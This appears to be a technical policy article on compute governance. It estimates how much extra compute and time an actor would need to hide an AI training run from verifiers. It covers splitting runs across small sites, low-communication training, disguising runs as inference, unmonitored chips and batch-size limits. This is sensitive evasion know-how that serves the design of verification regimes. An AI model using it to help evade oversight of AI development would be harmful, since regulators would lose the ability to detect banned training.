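# Compute and time penalties of disguising an AI training run

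## Training runs, chip monitoring and the evader's problem

The compute and time penalty of disguising a training run is the extra computing or calendar time a developer needs to reach a given model quality while hiding the run from whoever enforces the rules on it. It is a topic in compute governance, the branch of AI policy that regulates AI through the chips it runs on. Large runs need thousands of specialised chips, which very few companies can make. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and that ASML alone builds the most advanced lithography machines.

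Shavit (2023) proposed an early design for checking training rules through chips in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*. He assumed a "covert adversary", a party that gains from breaking the rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. This evader has to give up some of the conditions that make training fast, and how much it gives up matters a great deal to anyone designing a rule. A rich company or a state can absorb a 20% increase in compute or time, but a tenfold increase would put many projects out of reach, even where inspection is patchy.

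### What happens in a training run

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. To set these numbers during training, the developer feeds in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the chips repeat the same cycle thousands or millions of times.

The cycle starts with the forward pass, in which the chips run a batch of text, often several million tokens, through the model's layers and compute a probability for every possible next token. They then compare those probabilities with the actual next tokens to calculate the loss, a single number that is high when the predictions are bad. In the backward pass, the chips work back through the layers and compute, for each parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. This list of slopes is the gradient. The update then shifts every parameter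 a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and the next batch begins.

Counting the arithmetic is easy. In the forward pass each token costs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so two floating-point operations (FLOP). The backward pass costs about twice as much, because the chips compute slopes for the parameters and also for the intermediate results that link one layer to the next. The total is six operations per parameter per token:

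C ≈ 6 × N × D

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses the standard formula C ≈ 6ND, where C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. It lists Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula leaves out smaller terms, such as the computation that grows with the length of each text, but it is good enough for rules whose thresholds are set in powers of ten.

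### Why the chips must exchange data

One H100, the NVIDIA data-centre chip that is the field's usual unit of comparison, running at its full rated speed would take about 1,200 years to complete the Llama run. Developers therefore split a run across many chips, usually by combining three methods.

In data parallelism, several groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model, called a replica, and each replica runs the forward and backward pass on its own share of the batch of text. Its gradient therefore reflects only that share. If each replica applied only its own gradient, the copies would diverge and the developer would end up with many poorly trained models, so the replicas average their gradients and all apply the same update. The gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters. For the Llama model, at two bytes per entry, that comes to about 810 gigabytes from each replica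 at each update.

The other two methods exist because a large model does not fit on one chip. The chips must store the weights, the gradient and some running averages used in the update, which commonly take about 16 bytes per parameter in total. For 405 billion parameters that is roughly 6.5 terabytes, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes. Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer, so several chips share a single multiplication. The chips must combine partial results at every layer in both the forward and backward passes, so developers keep this traffic inside one server or rack, where the links are fastest. Pipeline parallelism gives the first layers to one group of chips, the next layers to another group, and so on. Each group passes on only its intermediate results, which is much less data, but groups sit idle while they wait for work.

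Inference, the running of a finished model, needs only the forward pass. With no gradient to average, each replica can serve its users without contacting the others, and its outside traffic is mostly text, at a few bytes per token. Scher and Thiergart (2024) base a proposal on this difference between inference and training in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Operators would arrange chips in pods of perhaps 128, with ordinary fast links inside the pod (they cite 400 gigabits per second) and a link to the outside as slow as 1 megabit per second. The outside link could carry about 30,000 tokens a second, but one exchange of the 810-gigabyte gradient over it would take 75 days.

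Training and inference differ in their need for fast links between groups of chips, not within them. Inference on large models also needs fast links inside a group, since a model like Llama 405B at 16-bit precision does not fit on a server with eight H100s. Scher and Thiergart concede that limits this strict could rule out permitted work with images or video. Shavit inferred from the same difference that once somebody has trained a forbidden model, others can copy the weights undetectably and run them on consumer graphics cards, so his scheme concentrates on training.

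### The thresholds

The strictest rule commonly used as an example is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Some existing models used more compute than the ban would allow, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, which the paper puts at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

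Their draft also requires operators to register any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and keep it in a monitored facility. One H100-equivalent means 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would reach the limit. The current text also caps memory at 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in sixteen H100s. At 16 bytes per parameter, that is enough to train a model of about 80 billion parameters.

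Under the draft, chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if links faster than 25 gigabits per second connect them, or if their owner has networked them "to perform workloads together". Because of the last condition, an evader who spreads a forbidden run over many small sites is still using a cluster that the owner must register, and is relying on nobody noticing.

The European Union and California impose duties based on the total compute used to train a model, but neither bans training above a threshold. According to Rahman's summary, the EU AI Act requires safety evaluations and adversarial testing for general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 requires transparency and incident reporting above 10²⁶ FLOP, with penalties of up to $1 million for violations. A developer evading these laws would be trying to avoid paperwork, tests and scrutiny, which is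 a weaker motive than avoiding a ban.

| Training compute | Rule | Consequence | Time on one 16-H100 site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Draft treaty | Approval and monitoring | 18 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | Draft treaty | Ban on further training of models that predate the treaty | 6 months |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Draft treaty | Ban on training | 5 years |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | Safety evaluations and adversarial testing | 50 years |
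| 10²⁶ FLOP | California SB 53 | Transparency and incident reporting | 500 years |

The times assume 16-bit arithmetic and chips that deliver 40% of their rated speed, which is about what large runs achieve. (Scher and colleagues give one week for 10²² FLOP, which corresponds to full rated speed.) At 40%, a single unregistered site is far too slow, which is why the treaty pairs a limit on training with a limit on clusters. Fifty such sites could finish a 10²⁵ FLOP run in a year if splitting the work added no overhead. If the evader instead needs three times the compute of an open run, a penalty multiplier of 3, the same job takes 150 site-years, and each added site raises the chance of detection.

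### What a verifier can observe

The verifier checks whether the computing an operator declares matches what the chips did. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the verifier must confirm that declared work was what the operator claims and rule out undeclared work, whether inside known data centres or on chips hidden elsewhere.

Koopmanschap and Barten, drawing on earlier work, estimate that satellites can reliably detect hidden chip sites only above about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 H100-equivalents. At the same ratio, a 16-chip site would draw 16 kilowatts, about as much as two home car chargers. They conclude that as the compute needed for a violation falls, the search for hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail.

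Inside a known data centre, the verifier has much more evidence. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) reviews the data that cloud companies already hold on their customers. Billing records show the number and type of chips and the hours of use, and customers can hardly falsify them. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the hours of use gives an upper limit on the compute that any one customer could have put into a run. Conversions between chips and compute are rough. The paper equates 10²⁶ operations with around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation, while using the H100 speed in the draft treaty gives about 38,000.

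A ceiling does not show what the chips were doing, but the verifier can look for signs of that in network traffic between machines, power draw, and telemetry, which is the chips' readings of their own activity, such as how busy their cores and memory are. Heim and colleagues expect a large training run to show up as tens of thousands of chips at fairly constant load, with regular traffic among them and little to the outside. They cite software that identified, with 95% accuracy, which of ten model designs an AI workload used. We can infer little from that result about an evader's workloads, because the researchers mostly generated the test workloads themselves, on few hardware set-ups. Heim and colleagues also warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high when each false alarm goes to a regulator.

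The most demanding check is to repeat the computation. In Shavit's design, firmware occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in a chip's memory, and the developer keeps a transcript of the run with its data, settings and intermediate weights. An inspector then checks whether retraining from the transcript would produce the snapshot. Scher and Thiergart describe a version in which a data centre that both sides trust re-runs a sample of the declared work. Recomputation is hard to fool, but it requires access to code and weights, which governments may come to guard very closely.

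### Four ways to hide a run

The literature estimates costs for four classes of evasion, and a real evader would probably combine several.

Fragmentation means dividing the run among sites or accounts that are each too small to attract a check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls one form of it "compute structuring", after the practice of breaking up bank transactions to stay below a reporting limit. Heim and colleagues doubted that splitting a run across cloud companies would work. A new generation of models typically needs about ten times the compute of the last. If the threshold were set just above current models, the evader would have to find more than ten providers with enough capacity and escape notice at all of them. This argument is about rented chips, so it applies less to a state that owns its hardware and can house it in ordinary buildings.

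Fragmented sites have only slow links between them. The second class of methods, low-communication training, suits such links because replicas train separately for many steps and rarely exchange updates. These methods make frontier training less dependent on large, visible clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats it as unclear whether they can keep up with the frontier, but warns that if they continue to scale, frontier runs could become harder to detect physically within a decade. *The Closing Window* (2026) lists possible responses, including capping the memory of unmonitored clusters and lowering the limit on their size, and notes that a lower size limit would make compute tracking harder and more intrusive.

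An evader who imitates permitted work trains in data centres that the verifier already watches, but alters the run so that its power draw, traffic or telemetry resembles inference or some other allowed activity. These changes make the chips less effective for training.

The fourth class moves part of the work to chips that nobody monitors, such as consumer graphics cards or data-centre chips sold before tracking began. Shavit accepted that these chips limit how small a run his system could detect. There may be many of them. The research organisation Epoch AI, whose data Koopmanschap and Barten use, counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which 15.7 million can be traced to an owning company. Some of the rest are attributed to China or belong to smaller known firms, but hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner.

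All four classes plausibly carry some penalty for the evader. Heim and colleagues wrote in two footnotes that the more a customer disguises a workload, the more efficiency it loses, and that in a run costing tens of millions of dollars "perhaps these losses could be significant enough" to make many kinds of disguise too expensive. They gave no figure and reported no experiment. Scher and Thiergart, writing in the same year about states as evaders, were less hopeful. They imagined a developer who makes training 20% slower so that it looks like inference, and judged that such an opponent could tolerate the slowdown. The 20% was an illustration, not a measurement. If that figure is roughly right, the slowdown will deter hardly anyone, and a verifier who relies on power and traffic readings needs some other way to make hiding expensive.

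## Choosing the baseline and the unit of the penalty

A claim that hiding a training run carries a threefold penalty means little unless we know the baseline and the unit. In one of Rahman's simulated runs, an evader spreads 544 NVIDIA GH200 chips over 34 sites, links them by 100-megabit internet lines and trains for up to two years. The chips perform about 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but after Rahman's deductions for splitting the work and for training too small a model, the result only matches an open run of 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

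### Three baselines

With the same 544 chips in one data centre, the developer could have used all 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP productively. The evader gets 4.3 times less useful compute than this baseline, and the whole difference is due to hiding.

The best run the same actor could do openly may be larger, because an evader may not risk hiding as many chips as it can afford. If this one could pay for three times as many chips as it hides, its penalty grows by another factor of three, to 13 in total. This figure is more useful for judging how much a rule hinders a particular company, but it depends on guesses about the company's budget and how much risk it would take.

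The third possible baseline is the current frontier. Rahman cites an estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5, a 2025 model that is no longer the frontier. The hidden model falls short of that by a factor of 10. But an open run on the same chips would also fall short, by a factor of 2.4, so part of the gap is not due to hiding. The gap also grows whenever someone else trains a bigger model. Under the draft treaty's ban, however, the evader would be well ahead of everyone who complied.

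| Baseline | Compute of the baseline run (FLOP) | Baseline divided by the hidden run's useful compute |
|---|---|---|
| Same chips in one place | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.3 |
| Same actor, with three times the chips | 8.3 × 10²⁵ | 13 |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 10 |
| Largest new run under the draft treaty | 10²⁴ | 0.16 |

The frontier comparison is still worth making because it shows how much the hidden model would matter, but it doesn't measure the penalty of disguise.

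### Five things an evader can lose

*Survey of Optimizers* (2026) defines a speedup as the amount of a resource (tokens, training steps, FLOP or seconds) that the baseline needs to reach a target, divided by the amount the new method needs. A penalty is the inverse of this ratio. The term is just as ambiguous, and people use it for at least five different losses.

Comparing a hidden run with a cluster that never stops overstates the penalty, because open clusters also lose throughput, the work their chips complete per hour. This happens when chips sit idle, usually because they are waiting for data from other chips. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from a Google team, simulates hardware failures in a single synchronized cluster that can keep running on its healthy chips. In the simulation, such a cluster does useful work 88% of the time with 150,000 chips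 and 40% of the time with 2.4 million.

Statistical efficiency is how much the model learns from each token. If it falls, the developer needs more tokens to reach the same training loss, even with every chip busy. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) shows that statistical efficiency can rise while processing speed falls. It compares two optimizers, Muon and the older AdamW, which are rules for turning a gradient into an update. On two language tasks, Muon's loss was 3 to 4% lower on average over training when both optimizers saw equal data. But Muon's steps took so long in the standard software that it processed tokens at less than half AdamW's speed, and AdamW did better at equal training time.

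A developer that stops at its planned compute budget, instead of training on extra tokens, accepts a worse model. The extra tokens and the worse model are often two measures of the same penalty, so an analyst can report either one, but adding them together would count the penalty twice. Quality also suffers when the sites have too little memory for a model of the right size. Analysts usually judge size by the Chinchilla rule, named after a DeepMind model, under which a developer gets the lowest loss for its compute with about 20 tokens per parameter. In Rahman's example, each site can hold only a 160-billion-parameter model, so the evader trains it on seven times the recommended number of tokens.

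Money and calendar time depend on how the evader handles the penalty. With a penalty of 4.3, it could buy 4.3 times as many chips and finish on the original date, keep the same chips and wait 4.3 times as long, or choose something in between. Chip prices also aren't exactly proportional to compute. Rahman lists a site with 50 older A100 chips at about $350,000 and one with 16 H100s at $400,000, before servers and networking, although their 16-bit computing rates are nearly equal.

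### The penalty multiplier

The penalty multiplier is the compute an evader must spend divided by the compute an open, centralized run needs for the same model quality. In Rahman's terms:

penalty multiplier = 1 / (η × χ)

The efficiency factor η is the share of a split run's compute that counts as equivalent centralized compute. The quality factor χ is the share of that equivalent compute that remains after allowing for a model that is too small or too large for its compute. In the example, η is 0.37 and χ is 0.625, so the multiplier is 1/(0.37 × 0.625), or 4.3.

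Rahman also writes that split training over 100-megabit lines costs about three times as much as centralized training. That is close to 1/η, which is 2.7, because he calculated it for a fixed amount of compute before applying χ, so the full penalty is higher. Applying χ in full may overstate the penalty, however. Rahman points out that developers often train small models for longer than the Chinchilla rule recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. If the open developer would also have accepted a χ of 0.9, the penalty falls from 4.3 to 3.9.

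The multiplier also leaves out the time chips sit idle, since η applies only to operations they perform. For the same 10²⁵ FLOP of centralized-equivalent compute, Rahman's cheapest design over 10-megabit lines needs 3,082 sites and $2.79 billion of hardware, compared with 34 sites and $30.7 million over 100-megabit lines. Yet the 10-megabit design has the lower multiplier, at 2.5. If both runs last the full two years, each site on the slower lines does only about a hundredth as much work. To convert the multiplier into a penalty in chip-hours, we multiply it by the share of time the chips would be busy in the open run and divide by the share in the hidden one.

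### Turning a rise in loss into compute

Most experiments on split training hold the compute fixed and report how much higher the model's loss ends up. To turn that into a multiplier, an analyst needs a scaling law, a curve fitted to ordinary runs of several sizes:

L = E + K × C^(−γ)

Here L is the final loss and C the training compute. E is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, K sets the scale, and the exponent γ controls how fast the loss falls. The analyst solves the equation for the compute at which an ordinary run would have reached the hidden run's loss, and divides the compute the evader spent by that figure. K cancels out:

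multiplier = ((L_hidden − E) / (L_open − E))^(1/γ)

The method follows *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), which recommends comparing models that share an architecture and training method wherever possible. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, used the method to measure the damage from repeated training text. In their worst cases, the model's loss rose by only 2 to 4%, but this was equivalent to wasting 19 to 33% of the compute. Wasting 33% of the compute is a compute multiplier of about 1.5.

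Small changes in loss cost so much because the curve is shallow. Take an open run that ends at a loss of 2.50 and a hidden one that ends at 2.55, which is 2% higher. If the floor is 1.90, the distance above it grows from 0.60 to 0.65, or by 8.3%. With the exponent that Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted, 0.317, the multiplier is 1.083 to the power 3.15, or 1.29. Other constants give quite different answers for the same two runs:

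| Floor E | Exponent γ | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1.90 | 0.317 | 1.29 |
| 1.90 | 0.20 | 1.49 |
| 1.90 | 0.10 | 2.23 |
| 2.10 | 0.317 | 1.45 |

Since the formula raises the ratio to the power 1/γ, halving γ squares the multiplier. The floor also affects the multiplier, especially when the runs are close to it. Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted three constants to six runs and treat their compute figures as point estimates only.

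Researchers do not agree on the shape of the curve relating loss to compute. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) compares the two best-known versions. Kaplan's has no floor and leaves out the compute spent on the embedding layers, which turn tokens into numbers, while the Chinchilla version counts all the compute. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) also fitted a curve with no floor, in which loss falls with model size to the power 0.0953. They used 20 tokens per parameter, so compute grew with the square of model size and the exponent for compute is half as large, about 0.048. When they tested DiLoCo, a form of low-communication training, with eight replicas of a 2.4-billion-parameter model, the loss was 2.351 instead of 2.326. On their curve, that 1.1% rise corresponds to a compute multiplier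 of 1.25.

The curve from Chudnovsky and colleagues could not convert this result because both losses lie below its floor of 2.365. The two teams used different text. A scaling law applies only to the data and training recipe behind it, and *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) adds that badly chosen training settings produce a worse law. The analyst should therefore take the law from well-tuned open runs on the same data as the hidden run.

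### When losses multiply

Two losses multiply if each takes a share of what the other leaves. Rahman can multiply η by χ because splitting the run wastes part of the compute, and training a model of the wrong size then uses the rest less efficiently.

Communication time behaves differently because it lengthens the run only when the chips have to wait for it. Suppose the replicas compute for 60 minutes between exchanges and each exchange takes 40. If the chips wait for the exchange, every cycle takes 100 minutes. If they keep computing during it, the cycle takes 60. A verifier who slowed the link by a third would then stretch the exchange to 60 minutes without lengthening the cycle. Halving the link speed would stretch both the exchange and the cycle to 80 minutes, because every minute of exchange beyond 60 adds a minute to the cycle. Charles and colleagues add communication time to computing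 time in their model of training time, but note that with overlap the communication term can drop out as long as computing takes longer. With overlap, replicas work with slightly old updates, which could reduce statistical efficiency somewhat. The Google team's paper reports that earlier experiments found little change in quality when the delay was short.

An estimate can also easily count the same shortage twice. An evader with slow links can let its chips wait, or it can exchange updates less often and accept slower learning. An estimate that combines the first plan's idle time with the second plan's slower learning describes a run nobody would choose. Likewise, if a site's line carries 100 megabits per second and a rule caps traffic at 40, only the cap constrains the evader.

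Separately measured effects can overlap. In *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026) trained a 178-million-parameter model with 64 replicas. Using the SOAP optimizer, they got a loss of 2.951 when the replicas synchronized every 30 steps, 2.958 when they synchronized at every step, and 2.816 in an ordinary run. They changed the averaging method between the two synchronization tests, so the comparison isn't perfect, but nearly all of the increase in loss over the ordinary run seems to come from the number of replicas. An analyst who attributed the whole gap at 30 steps to infrequent synchronization, then applied a second penalty for having 64 replicas, would count most of it twice.

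The same problem arises with improvements to training. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured several improvements one at a time and multiplied the results, which predicted a 21.7-fold reduction in compute. When they tested the improvements together, the reduction was 7.9-fold. Multiplying penalties from separate experiments likewise gives only a guess at the combined penalty until somebody tests the combination.

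### Mistakes in published estimates

A poorly tuned baseline makes the penalty for disguising a training run look smaller than it is. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that tuning only the learning rate in a recipe many papers had copied from GPT-3 made a 100-million-parameter model train up to twice as fast. With a twofold speedup, a true penalty of 3 would be measured as 1.5 against the untuned recipe.

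Results from Belilovsky and colleagues show how much the choice of baseline matters. Their 512-million-parameter model reached a loss of 2.663 with 96 replicas and an optimizer called SPlus. That loss is 2.0% worse than an ordinary run with SPlus, 0.6% worse than one with AdamW, and 3.9% worse than one with SOAP, the best of their ordinary runs. They compared each optimizer with itself to isolate the effect of adding replicas, which is reasonable. But for an evader's penalty the right figure is 3.9%, since an open developer is free to use SOAP.

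We should be suspicious when a split run beats the open one. Charles and colleagues found that DiLoCo with two replicas of a 10-billion-parameter model reached a loss 0.19% lower than ordinary training. But DiLoCo with one replica, which involves no splitting, reached the same loss. The gain came from the method's extra update step, which an open developer could use too.

Another common mistake is to treat a reduction in traffic as a measure of efficiency. In the 34-site example, replicas exchange updates every 19 steps and compress them about 150-fold, so they send nearly 3,000 times less data than in ordinary training, but the penalty is still 4.3. Charles and colleagues simulated the bandwidth needed to keep chips busy half the time while training a 405-billion-parameter model. Ordinary training needs 126.5 gigabits per second, and DiLoCo with an exchange every 100 steps needs 2.0. DiLoCo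 therefore needs 63 times less bandwidth, but the chips are idle half the time in both cases. If a paper's headline number is in gigabits or "times less communication", the reader has to look elsewhere for the loss at equal compute and the share of time the chips were busy.

Finally, a penalty measured on a small model may overstate or understate the penalty at the frontier. With eight replicas, Charles and colleagues found a loss 3.9% above the ordinary run at 35 million parameters but only 1.1% above it at 2.4 billion. By their curve, the multiplier drops from about 2.2 to 1.25. But the penalty for a poor split between parameters and data grows with scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that following Kaplan's older advice on that split instead of Chinchilla's wasted a factor of 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2 and 4 for models the size of Google's much larger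 PaLM. It therefore helps to know the largest model and the largest number of replicas that anyone actually trained. Rahman states that he fitted the main parts of η to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 replicas, then extended them to as many as 250 times more replicas.

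## How batch size limits splitting a run across small clusters

An evader who wants a hidden run to finish sooner can add sites. In ordinary synchronous training, the sites split each batch and average their gradients at every update. Each site needs a minimum amount of text per update, because otherwise its chips spend most of their time loading weights or waiting for each other. Doubling the number of sites therefore roughly doubles the batch. Past a certain batch size, the extra text improves each update very little, so the evader pays for more computing without finishing much sooner.

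### Why a larger batch stops helping

The developer wants the gradient (slope) of the loss over all the training text but only has enough compute to estimate it from a sample, called a batch. With a small batch, the estimate is mostly noise. Doubling the batch halves the variance of that noise, so the optimizer can safely take a larger step. With a very large batch, there is so little noise that two different batches give almost the same gradient, and doubling the batch again gains almost nothing.

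In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) trained a 610-million-parameter model on a fixed 12 billion tokens with different batch sizes. The loss was 2.563 with batches of half a million tokens, 2.592 with batches four times as large, and 2.891 with batches 32 times as large.

The standard account of this trade-off comes from McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*. Suppose the optimizer takes a step of size ε along the measured gradient. The expected change in the loss is approximately

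−ε|G|² + ½ε² × (GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B)

Here G is the true gradient, H the curvature of the loss, Σ the spread of gradients between single examples, and B the batch size. The first term is the progress downhill. The second is the cost of overshooting, and noise adds to that cost by an amount that shrinks as the batch grows. With the best choice of ε, the loss falls by

ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise/B), where B_noise = tr(HΣ) / GᵀHG

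When the batch size equals the gradient noise scale (B_noise), each step makes half the progress of a step with a noiseless gradient.

If each step makes less progress, the run needs proportionally more steps. Let S_min be the number of steps the run would need with an unlimited batch, and treat the noise scale as constant, renaming it B_crit. Then

S = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B)

The number of examples is the number of steps times the batch size, so E = S_min × (B + B_crit). As the batch shrinks, E approaches its minimum, E_min = S_min × B_crit, which gives

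E = E_min × (1 + B/B_crit)

The noise scale changes during training, so McCandlish and colleagues fitted the two equations to whole runs and defined the critical batch size as B_crit = E_min/S_min. For language models we can count examples in tokens. Compute is proportional to tokens when the model's size is fixed, so the factor 1 + B/B_crit applies to compute too.

| Batch size divided by B_crit | Data and compute, relative to the minimum | Steps, relative to the minimum |
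|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 11 | 1.1 |

An evader who quadruples the batch size from the critical batch size needs 2.5 times as much compute and takes only 37.5% fewer steps.

These figures are relative to a run with very small batches, which no developer would choose for a large model. The penalty multiplier is the hidden run's factor divided by the open run's. If the open run uses a fifth of the critical batch size (a factor of 1.2) and the hidden run uses all of it (a factor of 2), the penalty is 2/1.2, or about 1.67.

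McCandlish and colleagues call many of the assumptions in their derivation unfounded. The derivation treats the loss surface as a simple curve and assumes plain gradient descent, which developers of language models do not use. When they tested the result on eight tasks, including image recognition and the video game Dota 2, the noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within an order of magnitude.

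### How the critical batch size grows

Larger runs can use larger batches, so batch size limits an evader less as runs grow. In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) tested whether this is due to the larger model or the additional data. They trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters on C4, a public collection of web text. They defined the critical batch size as the batch size at which a run needs 20% more data than it would with an efficient small batch. By the equations above, this batch size is a fifth of B_crit.

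With the training data fixed at 3.07 billion tokens, the critical batch size grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.087, so a model ten times larger could use a batch only 22% larger. With the model fixed at 302 million parameters, it grew as the number of training tokens to the power 0.47, so ten times the data allowed a batch nearly three times as large.

Bergsma and colleagues reached almost the same exponent by a different route. They trained about 400 models of 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters, on 20 to 1,280 tokens per parameter. For each batch size, they fitted a curve of loss against tokens, read off how many tokens the model needed to reach a given loss, and then fitted the trade-off between steps and data. Their result, in sequences of 2,048 tokens, is

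B_crit = 0.0471 × D_min^0.462

where D_min is the number of tokens a run needs at an efficient small batch. Once they converted the law from Zhang and colleagues to the same definition and units, its coefficient was 19% higher than theirs. (There is some confusion about the original coefficient, which Bergsma and colleagues give as 22.91 and Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* as 17.75.) The law also fits an older result. For the 85 billion tokens used to train BERT, an early language model, it predicts a critical batch size of about 12 million tokens, and the developers of a large-batch method for BERT had found no speedup from going up to 16.8 million.

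Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured how the critical batch size changes within a run in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*. They resumed training from saved checkpoints of OLMo 1B and 7B, two open models from the Allen Institute for AI, using several batch sizes for 2 billion tokens each. They defined the critical batch size as the largest one whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the losses from smaller batches. It was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and levelled off at about 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or 16.8 million tokens. The pattern was similar in both models, which supports the finding that model size has little effect on the critical batch size.

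The plateau is hard to reconcile with a power law that keeps rising. Merrill and colleagues say it is unclear whether their measurements would add up to the growth that the other two teams found. At 2.4 trillion tokens the conflict is mild. Bergsma and colleagues' law gives a batch size of 51 million tokens if the run uses twice as much data and 10 million if it uses 20% more, and 16.8 million falls between those figures. At the 15.6 trillion tokens of Llama 3.1-405B, the law gives 120 million and 24 million, both well above the plateau. No published measurement at that scale settles the matter.

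Merrill and colleagues also found that the gradient noise scale underestimated the critical batch size of both models by several orders of magnitude. A verifier who relied on the noise scale would therefore greatly underestimate how far an evader could split a run.

*How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on the shape of the trade-off. Zhou and colleagues trained five models of 122 million to 1 billion parameters on a now common schedule in which the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, stays constant for most of the run. Small batches needed less data to reach a high loss, but large batches needed less data to reach a low one, which contradicts the equations of McCandlish and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues conclude that, under this schedule, developers should think in terms of a minimum batch size and an optimal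 batch size, both of which rise as the loss falls. However, they used the same learning rate at every batch size, while the earlier teams adjusted their settings, so a badly chosen rate may partly explain why small batches needed more data to reach a low loss.

*How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) offers a formula that fits the diminishing returns at large batch sizes and also allows the best batch size to be larger than one example. Bergsma and colleagues had already noticed that very small batches do worse than the older equations predict. The weakness of very small batches matters little to an evader with many sites, whose problem is batches that are too large.

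Another result suggests that newer training methods tolerate large batches better. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), a small model was trained on 10.4 billion tokens, and its loss rose by no more than 0.004 when the batch grew from 256,000 to 2 million tokens. Bergsma and colleagues trained a 610-million-parameter model on a similar amount of text, and its loss rose by 0.029 between half a million and 2 million. The models and data differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

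The critical batch size may also depend on which measure of performance the evader cares about. *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026) reports a critical batch size of about 570 for a model's loss, but only a third of that for its ability to rank the best answers first. That model predicts user behaviour, and it is not known whether language models show the same gap.

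### From batch size to a limit on sites

If b is the smallest batch that keeps one site busy, then

largest useful number of sites ≈ B_crit / b

This is a soft limit. At that number of sites the run already needs twice the minimum data, and each further site adds less.

For example, a model with 70 billion parameters that needs 2.4 trillion tokens at an efficient batch size takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train, the level at which the draft treaty bans training. If each site has 16 H100s, the most the treaty allows without registration, the weights, gradient and running averages take up about 1,120 of the site's 1,280 gigabytes of memory. At 40% of their rated speed, the site's chips together process about 15,000 tokens per second. The law from Bergsma and colleagues gives a critical batch size of 51 million tokens for this run. This is an extrapolation, because their longest run used 549 billion tokens.

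With fast links, b can be very small. According to Epoch AI, Falcon-180B, a 2023 language model, was trained on 4,096 chips with a batch of 4 million tokens, or about 1,000 tokens per chip. At that ratio, a 16-chip site needs four sequences of 4,096 tokens, and the evader could use about 3,100 sites. This estimate is generous to the evader. In Essential AI's *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), the smallest batches came to about 16,000 tokens per chip. At that ratio, the limit would be about 190 sites, though the developers chose their chip numbers to suit memory and were not looking for the minimum number of tokens per chip.

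Slow links between sites require a larger batch at each site. At every update, each site must send a 140-gigabyte gradient. If the chips cannot compute during this exchange, keeping them busy half the time requires computing for as long as the exchange takes. The batch at each site must be large enough to fill that time.

| Link at each site | Time for one exchange | Tokens per site per update | Largest useful number of sites | Total exchange time at the minimum number of steps |
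|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 gigabits per second | 45 seconds | 680,000 | 75 | 25 days |
| 100 megabits per second | 3.1 hours | 169 million | less than 1 | 17 years |
| 100 megabits per second, gradient compressed 150-fold | 75 seconds | 1.1 million | 45 | 41 days |

The 25-gigabit row uses the fastest link two sites can have under the draft treaty without counting as one cluster. On a 100-megabit line without compression, one site would need more than three times the critical batch size to stay busy half the time, so splitting the run is unworkable. The default 150-fold compression in Rahman's simulator comes from Covenant-72B, which used a low-communication method. That much compression might harm training more in a run that exchanges compressed gradients at every step.

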